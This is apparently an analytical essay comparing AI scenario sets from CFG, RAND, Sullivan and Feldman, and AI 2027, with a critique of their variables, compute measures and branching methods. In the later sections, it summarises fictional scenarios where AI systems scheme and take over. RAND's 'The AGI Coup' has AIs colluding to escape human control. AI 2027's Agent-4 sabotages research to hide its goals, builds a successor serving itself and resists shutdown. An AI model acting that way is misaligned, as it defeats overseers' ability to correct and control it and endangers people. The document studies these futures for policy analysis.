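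It is a poor choice for a government deciding whether to allow such models at all. To take invented figures, suppose a ban on releasing them prevents €10 billion of damage if criminals would have misused them on a large scale, and costs €4 billion in lost innovation if they wouldn't have. If *p* is the probability of large-scale misuse, the ban is worthwhile when 10*p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 29 percent. A ministry needs both scenarios to see that the decision depends on *p*. If it has only the misuse scenario, the ban will always look worthwhile.

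The rule also creates a correlation that nobody has found in the real world. Before the deletion, the combinations with powerful open models split evenly between misuse and no misuse. Afterwards, all the remaining ones have misuse, while the combinations without such models still include both. This pattern comes from the authors' choice of what to leave out, so a reader who compares the two groups may wrongly take it as evidence that openness causes misuse.

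CFG's summary for policymakers credits open models with enabling innovation and preventing concentrations of power. In A Bright Winter, the happier ending of Plateau, free models keep prices low and communities adapt them to their own languages, but the models companies release are older or smaller. In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, a company called OmniAI releases a model that rivals the best closed one. Within months, a group of researchers breaks its built-in protections against malicious retraining, and hackers then overwhelm small firms and local governments. Neither ending includes an open model this capable with protections that hold, so officials can't compare the two to estimate the value of better protections.

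The same caution applies to one of the lessons at the top of CFG's summary, that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely." CFG reasonably argues that existing AI could already change work and culture if enough people adopted it. But the scenarios themselves can't support the claim, because a set chosen for its relevance to policy would contain few non-disruptive futures, however likely they were.

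The way CFG recorded this rule has two further problems. First, the notation names open models together with failed guardrails, which is the misuse case CFG meant to keep. Second, the guardrails variable covers closed models and biological design tools but not open-weight models, so it would still be "true" if closed models were perfectly secure while criminals did enormous damage with an open one. To apply its rule properly, CFG needed a separate variable for whether large-scale misuse happens.

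### The rule on the American lead

CFG defines a narrow US lead over China as less than one year in its table of variables, but as at least one year in its explanation of the elimination rule. The rule works only with the first definition.

If an American company is the clear front-runner, it is at least a year ahead of everyone, including the Chinese. The US lead then can't be less than a year, so CFG is right to remove that combination under the first definition. Under the second definition, the US lead is a year or more, which follows from having such a front-runner. The rule would then delete one of the most ordinary futures in the set, so the second wording is almost certainly a mistake.

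The first definition also explains why the rule applies only when there is no multilateral agreement. With an agreement, an international consortium might be the front-runner, a year ahead of both American and Chinese developers, and the Americans could still be six months ahead of the Chinese.

Even the corrected rule doesn't account for the possibility that China is in front. If "less than a year ahead" includes being behind, a Chinese lead makes both statements true, and the rule deletes that future unless there is an agreement. If it doesn't, "false" covers both a large American lead and any Chinese lead, which are opposite situations for a European government deciding whose chips and models to depend on. A variable with three values (the US well ahead, the two close together, China well ahead) would have solved this, but it would have raised the total from 512 combinations to 768.

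### From 210 combinations to five scenarios

The four rules shrank the set less than the next step, in which staff grouped the surviving combinations by the kind of world they described and decided which groups a policymaker most needed to see. CFG ended up with ten scenarios, about the number it had expected to suit its readers.

For example, CFG's typical path to conflict between the US and China has automated AI research, a narrow US lead and no treaty. Under the published rules, 24 of the surviving combinations fit that description. Researchers have solved alignment in half of them, and the combinations also differ over open models and misuse. CFG folded a variation into another scenario when it thought the difference wouldn't change the implications for decisions. This is probably unavoidable with so many combinations, but alignment seems likely to matter a great deal in an arms race,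 and readers can't check CFG's judgement without seeing the scenario both with and without solved alignment.

Twenty experts from universities, governments and civil society then commented on the drafts, but CFG excluded people with direct industry ties. Their comments changed the substance as well as the wording. The first draft of Arms Race ended in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, so CFG wrote both endings.

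The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG presents them using only two variables: whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. These variables help a reader find a scenario, but they give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share a combination and differ in some other way.

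Each pair of endings shares a history, which helps with comparison because the reader knows exactly where the two futures diverge. In Plateau, the leading company makes one last attempt at a breakthrough by training a very large model. The attempt disappoints in A Bright Winter and succeeds in Decentralised Mayhem. But after that point, Decentralised Mayhem also has an open release, broken protections and governments that ignored warnings. A third ending, in which the breakthrough happens but the company that copies it keeps its model closed, would show whether the danger came from the capability or from the release.

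### Two common measures

To make the scenarios easier to compare, CFG estimated two quantities for each year. The first is the number of operations in the largest training run completed that year. The estimates start in 2024 with xAI's Grok 3 model, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Each scenario has its own growth factor and a rate at which growth slows as developers run into limits on electricity, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips.

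| Scenario | Endings | Initial yearly growth | Slowdown rate | Largest run in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | 2.5× | 0.7 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | 3× | 0.8 | 9.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | 3.25× | 0.85 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World | 3.25× | 0.875 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
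| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | 3.5× | 0.9 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |

The last column is calculated from the other figures by multiplying the growth factor by the slowdown rate each year after 2025. It leaves out special events, such as the AI accident that slows training in both endings of Diplomacy. In Plateau, the growth factor has fallen to 0.86 by 2028, so the largest training run is smaller than the previous year's. That fits A Bright Winter, where nobody trains a new large model that year.

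The earlier part of the Plateau story fits less well. The last attempt at a breakthrough, in 2027, uses five times as much computing power as any earlier public model, while Plateau's trend allows growth of only about 1.2 times. CFG doesn't list this run among its special events. Even Take-off begins below the historical trend, which CFG puts at four to five times a year since 2010.

The second measure is a score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and a score of 1 matches a strong human reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. CFG raises it by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in gradual-progress scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in faster ones, with exceptions for major events. CFG expects the test to stop being informative at a score of about 1.7.

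This ceiling is a problem in Take-off, the scenario where the measure matters most. Its two endings, The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, have identical scores from 2029 onwards. As their names suggest, the endings differ in whether people stay in control, which a test of research skill doesn't measure.

The scores and training figures also come from the stories. CFG calls the benchmark estimates demonstrative and advises readers to compare trends rather than single numbers. The graphs therefore show how far apart CFG imagined two scenarios to be, and when they separate, but they aren't evidence for either story. Both measures are also technical. CFG planned to add economic and social ones later, but in the published set readers can compare the scenarios numerically only on AI development, even though CFG worked to include many other factors.

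### Testing the compute measure against 2026

CFG uses training compute partly as a proxy for capability, but warns that the two don't always move together. By December 2026, compute looked like a less reliable proxy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records.

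That is less than a quarter of the figure CFG used for Grok 3 in 2024 and at most a twentieth of the Plateau trend's value for 2026. Someone who placed those Claude models on the compute graph would conclude that AI had gone backwards in a year when software time horizons exceeded every path in the OECD's scenarios.

Kaplan's statement doesn't prove the estimates of the largest run wrong. The measure covers every developer, and another company may well have trained something much bigger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that "most" also leaves room for Anthropic's own largest models to exceed 10²⁶. But the starting figure is somewhat suspect because it is an outsider's estimate. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that outsiders generally overestimate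 the computing power used to train Claude. That may not be true of xAI's model.

Better algorithms could easily outweigh the differences between the scenarios. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by how much less computing power developers need to reach the same capability. CFG assumed a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for the 17-fold gap between Plateau and Take-off in 2028 in about two and a half years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates improvements of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. At 16-fold, making up the gap would take about one year. The MIRI estimate covers later models' progress in matching an existing level of capability, so it may overstate how fast the frontier moves, but even a much lower rate would shrink the apparent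 distance between the scenarios.

The definitions have the same problem. An open-weight model counts as powerful in the CFG set only if its developer used more than 10²⁷ operations to train it. If Anthropic had published the weights of one of its 2026 models trained below 10²⁶, the variable would have stayed at "false". The model would also have been legal under the laws that governments pass in Decentralised Mayhem, which ban open publication above 10²⁶. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to measure but wouldn't go out of date in this way. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the compute threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵, IT之家 reports.

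The size of the largest training run also leaves out the computing power companies use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2. The company could add that compute without making its largest training run any bigger, so the CFG graph wouldn't show the change.

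Pretraining loss, another candidate for a common measure, has drawbacks too. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Scores on capability measures haven't sped up to match, according to Radar Digital. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because later training improved them.

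The second CFG measure now has a better replacement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs. This is closer to what CFG wanted to know than a score on seven tasks, and it has no ceiling at 1.7. However, it depends on companies letting outsiders check the figures and publish what they find, which Anthropic only partly did for METR's assessment.

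### Expert ratings and computed enumeration

CFG's staff made most of the cuts in internal discussions that outsiders can't repeat. Kilian and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*, relied more on a survey to make these judgements. Their 14 variables include the type of AI system, how widely it is available, competition between states, corporate safety standards and which region leads. A Chinese lead can be a separate value of that last variable.

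The researchers drew four scenarios from clusters in the experts' forecasts. Convergence Analysis reports their names as Balancing Act, Accelerating Change, Shadow Intelligent Networks and Emergence. The method looks for values that experts expect to occur together, so the variables don't need to be independent and nobody has to label them as upstream or downstream.

A survey makes the grounds for selection easier to inspect, and another team could repeat it with different experts. But it can also rule out futures because of a shared assumption. If most respondents believe that very capable AI will arrive with weak safeguards, the clusters will contain that pairing and leave out a future with capable, well-secured AI, even though nobody has shown it to be impossible. Planners usually use scenarios to look beyond the combinations they expect, so an unusual combination that CFG's staff found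 interesting may be more useful to them than one at the centre of a cluster.

An analyst using Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, describes a starting situation, the events that could happen, what each event requires, and what it changes. The program then looks for every distinct outcome it can reach within a set number of events and returns one story for each. It doesn't use ratings or discussion to choose between futures, and it doesn't rank the stories by likelihood.

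In a simplified version of Shell's oil problem, war breaks out, the US resupplies its ally, and the oil producers respond with an embargo. The analyst can add a rule that an embargo lasts only while the producers act together. The program then rejects any story in which the producers split up but the embargo continues. This rule applies to the whole sequence of events, whereas CFG's rules apply to one set of values with no dates.

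The main test covered wars among six countries. These form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which gives 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, Abdelwahed and colleagues obtained only eight stories. These included all three wars that broke out among the countries by the start of 2026. The result is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the paper in 2026, and knowing what had happened could have influenced which events they allowed. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the 2021 blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the production stops that followed in January 2024.

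Such a program could handle the loop between AI and public opinion. Misuse would make a backlash possible, which would make a law possible, and the law would prevent further open releases. The program could also produce the missing stories in which the backlash never comes. Relevance would still affect the selection, because the program checks each story against the analyst's list of concerns. But the list would be written down, and a ministry that wanted to see stories with open models but no mass misuse could change it and run the program again.

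Applying it to AI would be much harder than applying it to wars. Abdelwahed and colleagues could draw on a large database of events to describe relations between countries, and there have been enough wars to show roughly what precedes them. Nobody has a comparable record of treaties on advanced AI or of companies automating their own research. The analyst would have to decide, for example, whether the US and China could sign a treaty before a serious accident, and the program would treat the answer as a fact in every story it produced.

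## Scenarios that put geopolitics first: RAND's eight AGI futures and a three-question matrix

The OECD, the UK government and CFG all left open how powerful future AI will become. In RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (July 2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues instead assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, then varied who develops it and which countries benefit. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They chose scenarios for the size of their consequences, even though some were unlikely, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers.

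### Two axes and eight futures

The first axis is how centralised development is, with either several actors racing closely or one leading. The second is the geopolitical result: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. Combining the two axes gives eight scenarios.

| Scenario | Developers | Result | Main cause in the story |
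| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | US gains | Allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals chips |
| Cold War 2 | Several | Adversaries gain | China draws level with the US |
| The Wild Frontier | Several | Both lose | AGI is cheap and spreads beyond any state's control |
| The Corked Bottle | Several | Halt | An AI accident leads to a treaty |
| The New '90s | One | US gains | Washington controls AGI and rivals can't catch up |
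| Authoritarian Advantage | One | Adversaries gain | AGI suits centralised rule, while democracies suffer unrest |
| The AGI Coup | One | Both lose | AI systems work together and escape human control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Halt | China fears permanent decline and threatens war over Taiwan |

In Cold War 2, AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the US and China are ahead of everyone else. Each tries to deny the other research and resources, but they end up with roughly equivalent systems. Both deploy drones, autonomous submarines and AI cyberweapons amid tension over Taiwan, so a miscalculation could start a war. They have few opportunities to cooperate on safety.

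Pavel and colleagues count this parity as a gain for America's adversaries because the US loses its earlier lead. They considered a separate outcome in which both powers gain relative to the rest of the world, but merged it into the first two. The difference is small for an American planner, but a government in Jakarta or Nairobi might care about it more than anything else in the set, since in Cold War 2 each power tries to lock other countries into its own AGI.

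In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. Washington decides that wide access is too dangerous and takes direct control of development, in close partnership with American companies. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it, perhaps because export controls deny China enough chips or because strict security prevents theft. The US economy and armed forces grow stronger, American AGI speeds up research in fields such as materials and biology, and the US decides who else gets access. Much of this also depends on developers making AGI safe and policymakers containing the social disruption it causes.

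The Corked Bottle begins with an accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Governments, including those of the US and China, then sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors inspect data centres. The US and China both evade the treaty and keep funding the work at a slower pace. Verification is patchy, so each watches the other for signs of cheating, such as sudden scientific breakthroughs or a jump in economic growth. The treaty still keeps AGI away from non-state groups, partly because AGI remains hard to build.

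The Corked Bottle fits the halt category badly. Pavel and colleagues define a halt as development stopping before AGI exists, so that AGI has no effect on geopolitics. In this scenario, development continues, and suspicion about AGI dominates relations between the two strongest countries.

### When the result is an axis

Suppose an official wants to know whether centralised development is good for the US, and compares The New '90s with Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads. The US gains in both because the authors placed both in the column for American gains, so the comparison tells the official nothing about the effect of centralisation.

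Counting scenarios doesn't show whether centralisation matters either. The US gains in one of the four scenarios with a single leader and in one of the four with several developers. Because Pavel and colleagues filled every cell of the table, those proportions would be the same whether centralisation determined everything or made no difference. The table therefore can't demonstrate that centralisation is a crucial determinant of the outcome, although they say they designed the scenarios to do so. Their actual evidence is that interviewees regularly named centralisation as important. This offers some support, but they acknowledge that most interviewees were AI experts, who may have given too much weight to technical factors.

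Comparing scenarios with the same number of developers has a different problem. The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage each have one leader, but in The New '90s American policymakers manage the disruption from AGI. In Authoritarian Advantage, disinformation, unemployment and unrest overwhelm them, AGI suits authoritarian government, and Chinese investment in robotics succeeds. Any of these could explain why China wins, but none of them is an axis, and the axis that separates the two scenarios records only the outcome.

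Even the centralisation axis is imprecise. Cold War 2 counts as decentralised with two leading powers, but The AGI Coup counts as centralised with several companies racing each other.

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an earlier RAND paper, avoided the main difficulty because it sorted its four scenarios only by who controls AI development: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium. A scenario could then turn out badly for the country in control. When the US government takes over, for example, other governments may start their own programmes for fear of being left behind, and an arms race may follow. In The New '90s, the US government also takes control, but the scenario's place in the table requires the US to end up ahead.

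A Canadian set of scenarios from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) likewise uses only causes as axes. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five paths for capability, two levels of human control over AI and three values for the number of leading developers (many, two or one). From the 30 resulting combinations, they selected five for a workshop with the Canadian government in March 2025. Two of the five, Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, contain controllable superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive work. The main danger is an AI-driven war between the systems' owners if there are two or more such systems, and global tyranny if there is only one. A reader can trace that difference to the number of actors, but can't trace differences this way in RAND's table. However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota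 left geopolitical context out of their variables, so a foreign ministry would have to add the alliances and rivalries itself.

Starting from a result, as RAND does, still makes sense for assumption-based planning, the RAND method that Pavel and colleagues drew on. Planners list what a plan depends on and then watch for signs that an assumption is failing. If the US wants to end up in The New '90s, it can ask what would have to be true. The paper's conditions include an American lead that others can't copy and AI that favours attackers. The lists of assumptions are more informative than the table. They show, for instance, that Cold War 2 depends on AGI being expensive and The Wild Frontier on its being cheap. Another team could make cost an axis and treat the winner as a result of it.

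That team would also need to explain how AGI turns into national power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes five mechanisms: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects of the other four. CNAS stresses that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at an acceptable cost, and might fail to do so. The US could therefore build AGI first and gain little, an outcome RAND's table doesn't include.

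### Three questions about AI and China

Sullivan and Feldman built the eight futures in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 27 January 2026) entirely from causes. They ask whether AI progress will accelerate to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student, previously built AI systems for the US government.

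| World | AI progress | Copying | China | What the US faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Sole leadership |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Uncontrolled spread |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race |
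| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI abroad |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Ordinary commercial competition |

Sullivan and Feldman define success for the US separately from the matrix's axes, as stronger national security, broad prosperity and democratic values, and ask which policies would achieve it in each world.

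The set includes every combination of answers, so it contains 12 pairs of worlds that differ in only one answer, four pairs for each question. Eight worlds are more than Wack thought an audience could use, but Sullivan and Feldman give each one only a few paragraphs, without the dated events or characters in CFG's stories.

Superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy in both World One and World Two, which differ only in that China is racing in World One. There, the US might need a new Manhattan Project, with public money, military-style secrecy and perhaps emergency powers over industry. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. The two countries might agree to slow down, but distrust and the rewards for cheating would make the agreement fragile. In World Two, Sullivan and Feldman think the US probably wouldn't need a Manhattan Project. It could slow its own work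 to let safety catch up, without China's agreement.

People often conflate the claim that superintelligence is close with the claim that China is racing. On Sullivan and Feldman's reasoning, an advocate of an emergency national programme has to show both, because superintelligence is equally achievable in World Two, where China isn't racing. Protecting the leading models from theft is worthwhile in both worlds, so a government could start on that before it knows whether China is racing.

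Another pair, Worlds Five and Seven, differs only in how easily rivals can copy, and this changes the value of export controls. The controls help slow China down when copying is hard, but they bring less benefit when it is easy and might even hurt the US by making it harder to sell its systems abroad.

These comparisons show Sullivan and Feldman's reasoning, which a critic can dispute, but they don't measure what would happen. The answers to the three questions also affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the US reached superintelligence, so World Two could quickly become World One. An American crash programme based on a mistaken belief that China was racing might have the same effect.

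Some real situations fall between the answers. Sullivan and Feldman accept that China may take a middle path but think its overall behaviour will come close to either racing or not racing. Seven months later, CNAS described China's approach to AGI as a messy and still-developing mix, in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. The question about progress has a similar problem because it combines two variables. Its second answer is AI that is both bounded (it reaches limits, at least for a while) and jagged. AI in late 2026 was jagged, but METR's results showed no sign of a limit.

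### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND has also observed how officials respond to AGI scenarios in its Day After AGI exercises, which last two hours and need no preparation. 10 to 16 players usually act as senior members of the US National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players face a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response for the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. Unless briefed otherwise, players assume that technology and politics are much as they are today.

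Girven reported in autumn 2025 that RAND had run 52 of these exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players vary a good deal. Four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, held from spring 2025, had 50 players: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had only officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. A later scenario about an AI-designed virus had 119 participants over ten runs (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026).

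In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and players wanted largely incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

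Another scenario, Two Moonshots, led to disagreement over a point the briefing appeared to settle. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Players first learn that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

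Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Attitudes to risk also mattered. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

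### A fixed word with different meanings

All the players in a Two Moonshots session heard about the same Chinese programme and the same American company. The briefing also included the arrival of AGI but didn't define the term, so players could understand it differently, even though an author would normally describe it as held fixed. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require AI to match people at every intellectual task, while others emphasise AI that can rapidly reach superhuman levels. A player with the first definition in mind may picture years of gradual deployment, while one with the second may think the government has only weeks to act.

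This can spoil a comparison between scenarios. Suppose RAND reran Two Moonshots with a Chinese budget of $400 billion to test whether a larger programme would provoke a harsher response. If more of the new players thought of AGI as rapidly self-improving, they might recommend harsher measures for that reason alone. The organisers could easily attribute the harsher response to the budget when it came from the players' definition of AGI.

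An author can reduce the problem by replacing "AGI" with a list of facts, such as which jobs the system can do, what it costs to run, whether it can improve itself without help, and how soon a competitor could copy it. Organisers could also ask players beforehand how they define AGI. Players would still have to judge how fast a given ability changes the world. Sarma and colleagues describe this as the gap between capability and deployment.

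But the vagueness was useful for RAND's main purpose. In a real crisis, a president might well hear "we have AGI" from a company that wants money, with no agreed way to test the claim. Players in Two Moonshots recognised that they had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. A precise definition in the briefing might have hidden that need.

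The eight RAND futures have the same problem, and it does more harm here. The set is supposed to take capability as given, but capability changes from one scenario to the next without appearing as a variable. Pavel and colleagues define AGI as human-level AI. Only AGI appears in The New '90s, but AI development in The AGI Coup goes on to produce clearly superhuman systems, and some actors in The Wild Frontier train superintelligence. Governments lose power in the latter two scenarios, and part of the reason may be that the AI is stronger, regardless of who develops it.

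### National strategy without a date

Putting geopolitics first suits a government that has to choose a strategy before it knows how AI will develop. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that officials pick the world they consider most likely, test each proposal against it, and check how much damage the proposal would do in the worlds where the US is most exposed. They want intelligence agencies to watch for changes that bear on each of the three questions, such as a change in Chinese investment, and update the odds. Another country could use the same procedure but would need different questions. For a middle power, whether the leading countries will share access may matter more than which of them leads.

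None of this helps a government judge whether or when AGI will arrive. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible, and CNAS stipulates that it already exists or is about to. Sullivan and Feldman treat superintelligence as uncertain, but their matrix has no probabilities or dates. If World One began in 2028, a programme to train more AI researchers would produce few of them in time, and the US would have to rely on the people, chips and power stations it already has. If it began in 2045, emergency spending in 2027 could exhaust public support nearly two decades before it was needed.

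## AI 2027: one detailed storyline with a single branching point

Sullivan and Feldman put no dates on their eight worlds, whereas *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows one world, mostly month by month, from mid-2025 to 2030. Its scope is very wide, with spies, company executives, two governments, the stock market and public opinion all affecting the plot. But each variable has only one value until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to slow down and the story splits into two endings.

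Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his coauthor Eli Lifland has ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. They call AI 2027 a scenario, one of many possible futures. They also write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", so it is partly a forecast.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to do AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 model speeds up algorithmic progress by 50 percent. Agent-2 raises the pace to three times normal in January 2027, and China steals a copy the following month. In March, Agent-3 becomes a better programmer than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4, in September, is better than any human at AI research as a whole, and its copies raise the pace to about 50 times normal. If nobody slows the company down, it has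 superintelligence by December.

These multiples apply only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. In the story, computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

Meanwhile, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that might expose its real goals. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the White House sets up a committee to run OpenBrain jointly with the company's managers.

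Some of these steps rest on published calculations and others on the team's judgement:

| Step in the story | Date | Main basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agents improve and begin to speed up research | 2025–2026 | Trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores |
| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | Judgement, with a supporting security forecast |
| AI surpasses the best human programmers | March 2027 | Timelines model |
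| AI surpasses the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | Takeoff model |
| Agent-4 works against OpenBrain | September 2027 | Judgement, using one of several hypotheses about AI goals |
| Staff notice, and one of them leaks the evidence | September–October 2027 | Judgement |
| The committee votes | October 2027 | Judgement |
| Superintelligence arrives, without a slowdown | December 2027 | Takeoff model |

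The timelines model extends the trend in METR's time horizons and allows for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. For each later milestone, the takeoff model estimates how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds them up. At a steady tenfold speedup, for example, a step that would take people four years takes just under five months. The team thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

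A calculation can support a scenario's date without having produced it. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team did much of its computing-power forecast early and used the numbers in the story. It did the other two forecasts later, when moving superintelligence to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped set the spacing between milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained what the team already believed.

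The plot depends just as much on the judgements. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that it is very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. Then there would be no leak, and probably no vote.

### What changes besides the vote

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. Governments come to depend on this successor. In 2030, an AI descended from the successor and its Chinese counterpart kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, builds models whose reasoning people can read, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with systems that follow human instructions. People survive, though a small group has enormous power.

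The two histories are identical until two of the ten committee members change sides, so nothing before October 2027 can explain why humanity dies in one ending and survives in the other. This makes the pair close to a controlled comparison of one governance decision. CFG's paired endings also share their histories, whereas any two of the UK scenarios differ in at least five variables from the start. The later events in the two endings are also similar. Both include a robot industry in special economic zones, a misaligned Chinese AI, and a US–China deal that the two countries' AIs negotiate.

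But some important differences don't follow from the vote, including a second political decision. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry, to shut down rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, letting it recover the lead it lost by slowing down. The race ending has no such takeover, so a reader can't tell how a slowdown would have gone without one.

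Another difference is that alignment is solved quickly. The committee votes in October, and by January OpenBrain has an aligned model. The vote brings in several dozen outside experts and gives them time, but it doesn't change how hard the problem is. If alignment had taken five years to solve, a few months' delay might have led to much the same disaster as the race. The effect of the vote therefore depends on the difficulty of alignment, a variable that the story holds at a favourable value. The scenario has no third ending in which the committee slows down and the researchers fail.

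The team knew this was a weakness. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for some time to write a slowdown that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't make the necessary geopolitics realistic. In the slowdown ending's epilogue, which *AI 202X* quotes, they also describe their assumptions about technical alignment as "optimistic".

Kokotajlo and colleagues also used a different method for each ending. They wrote the race ending first, by asking what seemed most plausible at each point. They then went back to the branch and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. This second ending was required to be good, much as RAND's The New '90s was required to show American success. Comparing the endings can therefore help readers see how slowing down might help, but it isn't evidence that slowing down would work.

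A later variant from the same team, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), is somewhat harder to compare with the original. In it, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Both changes are reasonable, but because the team made them together, a reader who compares the new story with the old slowdown can't tell whether the closer competition or the AI's resistance matters more.

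### The case for detail

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 in such detail because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely they thought something was.

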